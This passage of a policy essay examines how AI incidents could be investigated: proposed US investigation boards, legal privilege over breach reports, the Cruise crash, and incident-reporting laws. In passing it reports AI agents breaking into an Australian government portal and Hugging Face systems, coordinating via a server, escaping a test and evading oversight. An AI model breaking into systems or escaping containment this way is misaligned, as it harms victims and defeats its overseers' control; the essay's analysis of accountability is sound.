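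The dismissals left a report unfinished and also lost the experience the board had built up. A dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected any successors to have to start almost from scratch. A board free of commercial pressure can therefore still be vulnerable to political pressure.

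### The 2026 bills

Two bills introduced in autumn 2026 would each create a board. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first in September. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Its board would sit within the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

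| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations | National Cyber and AI Investigations Board |
| Position | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for five years, with no more than three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
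| Subjects | Major cyber incidents, near misses, shared weaknesses and gaps in oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
| Power over evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information |
| Fault | The board assigns none | The board assigns no civil or criminal liability |
| Opening an inquiry | The board investigates major incidents | A majority vote, using published criteria |

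The details of Markey's bill come from Johnson and from ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The details of the ROOT CAUSE Act come from Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Neither account of the act mentions subpoenas. If the new board could not issue them, it would have much the same weakness as the old one, because a developer could still refuse to hand over its training records.

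Markey's board would have stronger powers and, if the courts upheld its fixed terms, more protection from dismissal. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its board back in the department whose acting head removed all the previous board's members, although Congress would establish this one by law and regularly review its work.

Both boards would deal with cyber incidents, so an AI system that flattered vulnerable users or gave dangerous medical advice would probably fall outside their remit, however serious the harm. Even the Hugging Face break-in might be a borderline case for Markey's board. Johnson describes its remit as AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov says it also covers other systems, particularly those supporting critical infrastructure.

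A board also can't use a subpoena to investigate an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had broken into an Australian government statistics portal in June. Australia's prime minister said the company notified his government on 10 September, by writing to a general inbox. Markey's bill would set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, which might reveal some cases. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The New York Times that reporting of incidents and containment failures needs to be mandatory. For a board with few staff, early notice of every serious incident might be as useful as the power to compel evidence about a few.

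The sources covering the bills report only that they have been introduced. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help Markey. But President Trump could veto a bill, and if he signed Markey's, he would appoint the members.

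### Objections to a board

Few people could do this work, and many of them have worked for the companies that a board would investigate. The Washington Times made the same point about the old board, because cybersecurity experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients. A board that excluded everyone with such ties wouldn't have enough expertise, but including them could bring back the conflicts it was meant to avoid. The NTSB handles this by having companies lend technical staff to an investigation while it keeps control of the analysis and the final report. An AI board could do the same, and could also hire groups such as METR, which would then no longer depend on the company's invitation.

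A board would also hold secrets worth stealing, such as raw reasoning, security flaws and training methods. A leak could help attackers as well as rivals, a serious risk that calls for strict handling more than for denying access. Board staff could read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, as METR did, and take away only what they needed. The board would still have to publish enough to explain the causes. The NTSB described specific faults in Uber's software without publishing the software.

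Delay is harder to avoid. The Uber report took 20 months, by which time the company had changed how it tested its cars. A report that slow on an AI incident might describe a model that nobody uses any more. The NTSB partly solves this by publishing early facts, as it did in its preliminary report on the Uber crash after about two months. An AI board could do the same, and it would need the power to order a developer to preserve the model, the environment and the logs on the first day. But METR published its findings within a month of starting work, and a new board might take years to become that fast. It would be sensible to keep voluntary inquiries for quick answers and have the board examine the few incidents that need compelled evidence or a study of management.

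Finally, a new board could duplicate the work of others. CISA, state attorneys general and congressional committees may all want access to the same records and engineers. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction. But those bodies mostly look for violations or gather material for new laws, while a safety board would look for ways to prevent the next incident. Congress could reduce the burden by having one body preserve technical evidence for all of them. Interviews would have to stay with the safety board, or engineers would probably stop speaking candidly.

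## How legal exposure affects the findings

Writing down what engineers say exposes the company, as well as the engineers, to legal risk. Suppose a report records that on-call staff learned on 27 June that agents were using a server as a message board, and advised letting the test continue. An investigator would count this among the most useful findings about the Hugging Face break-in, but a claimant's lawyer would use it to argue that the company carried on despite a warning.

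### How a finding becomes evidence

Before trial in an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question the other's employees under oath, a process called discovery. If a company writes in a report that its safeguard was inadequate, the claimant can usually show that sentence to a jury. Regulators and prosecutors can demand the report too.

In the United States, prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and hacking offences generally require intent. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of AI agents files a criminal complaint, and must indict if an offence is plausible, which overstates the US position. But prosecutors could look for evidence of intent in internal findings, so lawyers care about the wording. Anthropic published "recklessness" as one of its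 two diagnoses of the Claude incidents. In criminal law, the word usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Anthropic was describing its models, which can't be defendants, but a cautious lawyer might still have asked for a different word.

American companies can withhold some documents under legal privilege, which has two main forms. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, explain how they apply to investigations:

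- **Attorney-client privilege** covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to an outside expert who helps the lawyer give that advice.
- **Work-product protection** covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A claimant can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent.

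Neither form covers the underlying facts. A company may be able to withhold its lawyer's memo about a server log, but not the log itself. It can also lose attorney-client privilege by showing the memo to outsiders.

An inquiry into an AI incident nearly always has both a legal and an engineering purpose, so a court would have to decide which purpose the report was written for. The closest precedents are rulings on reports about data breaches.

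### Three breach reports that companies had to hand over

In 2019, a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate any breach, and paid for it from a budget for "business critical" expenses. Within days, the bank and its outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, who shared it, directly or through others, with the board, four regulators, the bank's accountant and about 50 employees.

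In June 2020, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the breach to the customers who were suing. The court accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits, but found it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without them. The bank's two contracts with Mandiant described identical services. Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on call. The court answered that companies could use a different investigator, scope or team for the legal work.

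Clark Hill, a law firm, tried to show that it had done this. After a cyberattack in September 2017 exposed a client's confidential information, the client sued. The firm said its usual security company, eSentire, had investigated for business purposes, while Duff & Phelps, hired by its outside lawyers, had investigated for legal ones. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found little evidence of two inquiries, since eSentire's work seemed to stop just as Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had also said that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and the consultants they hired. The judge read the Duff & Phelps report privately and found pages of security recommendations. The firm had also shared the report with IT staff and the FBI. The court ordered Clark Hill to hand over the report and answer the client's questions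 about why the attack happened.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, received two security alerts in May 2019. It hired a law firm the same day, and the law firm hired the investigators Kroll the next day. Their contract said the purpose was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ruled that Kroll's report was not protected as work product. It reasoned that a company that didn't yet know whether it had suffered a breach couldn't have believed that lawsuits would follow. The executive who signed the contract also testified that he hadn't been contemplating lawsuits, and Rutter's conceded that Kroll would have done the work regardless. According to the law firm Traub Lieberman, the court also rejected attorney-client privilege because Kroll and the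 company's IT staff were not providing legal help. The order covered Kroll's communications with Rutter's as well as its report, according to Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* (2021).

These rulings give companies a reason not to investigate every failure, because a company that always does so will find it hard to argue that it wrote a particular report only because of a lawsuit. Rutter's also hurt its case by describing the purpose of its inquiry as an open question, as an investigator should.

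An appeal court has since taken a view more favourable to companies. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, commissioned two internal investigations after federal charges against a state official implicated it in a bribery scheme. Shareholders sued and asked for the results. A lower court ordered FirstEnergy to produce everything it had withheld (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). The Sixth Circuit reversed that order on 3 October 2025 (DLA Piper, *Sixth Circuit protects privileged materials and work product from internal investigation*, 2025). It held that attorney-client privilege depends on whether a company sought legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice" (quoted in Mondaq, *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp Mandamus Decision*).

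The decision helps companies that use a lawyer's findings to run the business. But it binds federal courts in only four states, and it concerned lawyers investigating suspected misconduct. A technical report on why an AI agent escaped from a test looks more like the reports by Mandiant and Kroll.

### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied how lawyers had responded to this uncertainty. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They then sent participants a summary of the findings and asked whether anything seemed wrong.

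None of the 23 lawyers said they always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. One lawyer used to get a written report about 75 per cent of the time, but after the Capital One ruling went without one at least 75 per cent of the time.

When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually helped shape it. One lawyer asked that the report contain no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable.

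Several lawyers especially wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. If an investigator recommends nine changes and the client makes three, a claimant can point to the other six after the next breach. A federal rule of evidence generally stops claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but it offers little protection to a company that leaves recommended changes undone.

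Many lawyers thought giving the advice orally was enough, but investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person listening may soon leave the company. Another said that IT managers can use a written report to get funding for repairs. Lawyers sometimes passed on technical advice themselves, which investigators compared to a game of telephone.

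Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when it showed that the company had good security. As a result, a company learns more from these reports about the incidents it handled well than about its worst ones.

The study can't establish how common these practices are or measure their effect on later breaches. The researchers found many participants through insurers' lists and recommendations, and didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers. Investigators also have a stake in the answer because they sell reports, and some lawyers dismissed the investigators' recommendations as marketing. But the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate a practice that makes them look bad, and their accounts agree with the investigators' on the main point.

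The same caution would weaken corrective actions after AI incidents. If an action has a named owner, a deadline and a measure of success, a claimant can more easily prove that the company failed to carry it out. OpenAI's public plan has few of these details, which may be due to legal advice or because the company wrote it quickly.

### Running two inquiries

Lawyers often suggest a two-track investigation, in which one team works for the company's lawyers and another investigates so that the company can learn. Squire Patton Boggs' *3 Ways to Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (2021) recommends considering this when a company needs the findings for business reasons. The retailer Target had used two tracks after a data breach. A court protected most of what the lawyers' team produced from disclosure. Target disclosed the work of the other team, which found out how the breach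 had happened.

The main benefit of having separate learning and legal teams is that the learning team can make recommendations and share them with every engineer who needs them, while the legal team can tell the lawyers frankly how strong a claim might be.

The risk is that the legal team gets the best investigators and the first interviews, while the learning team gets what is left. Clark Hill's second inquiry barely seems to have existed. And because the learning team's report has no protection, lawyers may press that team to leave things out. A company can reduce these problems by writing a few rules before an incident:

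- Both teams work from the same preserved records.
- The learning team covers causes and remedies in full, and has its own budget.
- If the legal team finds a continuing danger, it tells the learning team at once, without its legal analysis.
- Lawyers can correct errors in the learning report and ask for caution about disputed facts, but they can't remove a finding.

Lawyers will dislike the last rule, and a company facing a very large claim may refuse to adopt it. In that case, readers of the learning report should at least know that lawyers were able to remove material from it.

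### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her seriously.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from several agencies, planning to show them a video of the crash without describing it. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, citing safety and the information Cruise had withheld.

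In January 2024, Cruise published two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with officials and the press, and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on its search for the technical cause.

| Question | Quinn Emanuel | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car move after hitting someone? | Left this to Exponent | The software mistook the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, so it pulled over |
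| Why didn't officials hear about the dragging? | Poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators | Outside its task |
| Did leaders mean to deceive officials? | It found no evidence that they did | Outside its task |
| Why had Cruise's design and testing allowed this failure? | Outside its main task | It explained the fault in the software, but not the management decisions behind it |

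Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. An engineering team probably wouldn't have discovered this, because the evidence was in messages between staff. Exponent found that the woman's legs were visible to the car's camera and that the software had briefly detected them, which a law firm couldn't have worked out from emails.

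The last question in the table matters most for preventing a similar failure in another part of the software. An investigator using CAST would have asked who decided what the car should do after a collision, and what they knew about cases where the software misidentified the type of collision. When a company splits an inquiry between lawyers and engineers, both groups may see these questions as outside their job.

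Cruise agreed to three financial penalties:

- $112,500 to California's utilities regulator in 2024, for withholding information
- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or left out, not for the dragging itself. A company that leaves facts out of its account to limit one legal risk can therefore create a worse one. The fines were small for a company owned by General Motors, but without its permits Cruise could not run its driverless cars on California's roads.

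### Duties to report

AI companies increasingly have to report serious incidents, even if their lawyers would prefer that they didn't. The deadlines below for Article 73 and SB 53 come from Sidhu and colleagues' summary.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice, probably from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
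| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed it, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Published July 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
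| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes a delay to the rules that define obligations for high-risk systems. The dates for Article 73 follow from that delay. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until those rules apply.

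Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's causes, though it doesn't have to wait for their permission. A provider that keeps an untouched copy of the model, prompts and environment can experiment on another copy with much less risk of breaking this rule.

The EU code requires a report to include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is much better than California's form, which doesn't have to include a question about the cause. The developer can add these details as it learns them, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But a developer could meet these requirements without explaining why managers approved the safeguards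 or why staff missed a warning.

Reporting laws can also ensure that companies don't lose protection by complying. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Schwarcz and colleagues note that under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, filing a required report doesn't waive legal privilege.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would give AI developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to the Gladewater Mirror. It would cover attempts to evade human oversight even when no one is injured, and would let companies file an early report and complete it later. The bill would capture many more near misses than California's law does.

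Federal agencies can also investigate without a new law. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. An open inquiry, though not a finding of wrongdoing, strengthens a developer's argument that it is preparing later documents because it expects litigation. It also gives the developer's lawyers more reason to take charge of those documents.

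### Late notice to Australia

None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Australia that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did warn Australia on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after it learned of the June intrusion. California's law wouldn't normally require a report where nobody was hurt, and any report would have gone to California. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

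Delay can destroy evidence. If the portal had kept its logs for only 90 days, it would have had nothing from before 12 June by 10 September. Investigators would then have had to rely on OpenAI's records to learn what the agent had read. By comparison, Anthropic took three days after finding the incidents to notify the organisations Claude had attacked.

The dates don't show that legal caution caused OpenAI's delay, since the company may have needed time to confirm which files the agent had reached. A duty to warn known victims within a few days would make the reason less important. The warning could contain only the time of the intrusion, the accounts and addresses the agent used, and a named contact. The victim could use this information to save its logs, and OpenAI would not have to explain the cause first.

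### Laws that protect learning

Some industries have direct legal protection for safety findings, so companies don't need to present an inquiry as legal advice. Federal law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The board can therefore name a probable cause without deciding who pays. Claimants can still use the factual reports of the board's investigators, who can testify about what they saw but not about their opinions.

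NASA's confidential reporting system protects the person who reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the Federal Aviation Administration can still record that the violation occurred. The protection excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, and pilots with a recent violation.

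American hospitals have a legal protection closer to what an AI company might want. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, which collects such analyses and looks for patterns. Courts generally can't order the hospital to disclose that analysis, although a judge can allow its use in some criminal cases. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original documents, even if the hospital sends copies to the organisation.

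There is little evidence on how much these laws improve safety. People file many reports with NASA, so the promise seems to encourage reporting. But aviation became safer for many reasons, and nobody has run a trial comparing airlines with and without confidential reporting.

### What victims would lose

Claimants' lawyers object that protecting reports from disclosure denies evidence to injured people, who usually know least about what went wrong. A patient may know that an operation failed but not that three earlier patients suffered the same error. A hospital could also be tempted to put embarrassing facts only in documents it expects to keep secret. Florida's Supreme Court addressed part of this problem in 2017. It ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* that the federal privilege did not cover incident records that state law required hospitals to keep, so patients could still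 get them.

The laws address the objection by treating analysis separately from facts. After a plane crash, a victim's family can use the factual record, hire its own engineers and question the airline's staff under oath. A patient can give the medical record to another doctor. The family and the patient lose an official opinion about the cause, which would be persuasive in court, but can build a case without it.

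The separation would work less well for AI unless legislators adapted it. If an agent attacks a company, the company has its server logs, but the developer has the transcripts, prompts, alerts and model. The victim's expert can't examine these the way an engineer examines wreckage. If the developer deletes or withholds them, the victim loses the facts as well as the analysis.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a partial solution to this problem for cyber incidents. A company's investigation would be confidential whether or not a lawyer ran it, but the company would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. For AI incidents, that evidence could include the relevant transcripts, the model version, the system prompt, the permissions, and a record of which staff received each alert and when. A court could restrict who sees trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Victims'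 experts would also need supervised access to the model to run their own replays.
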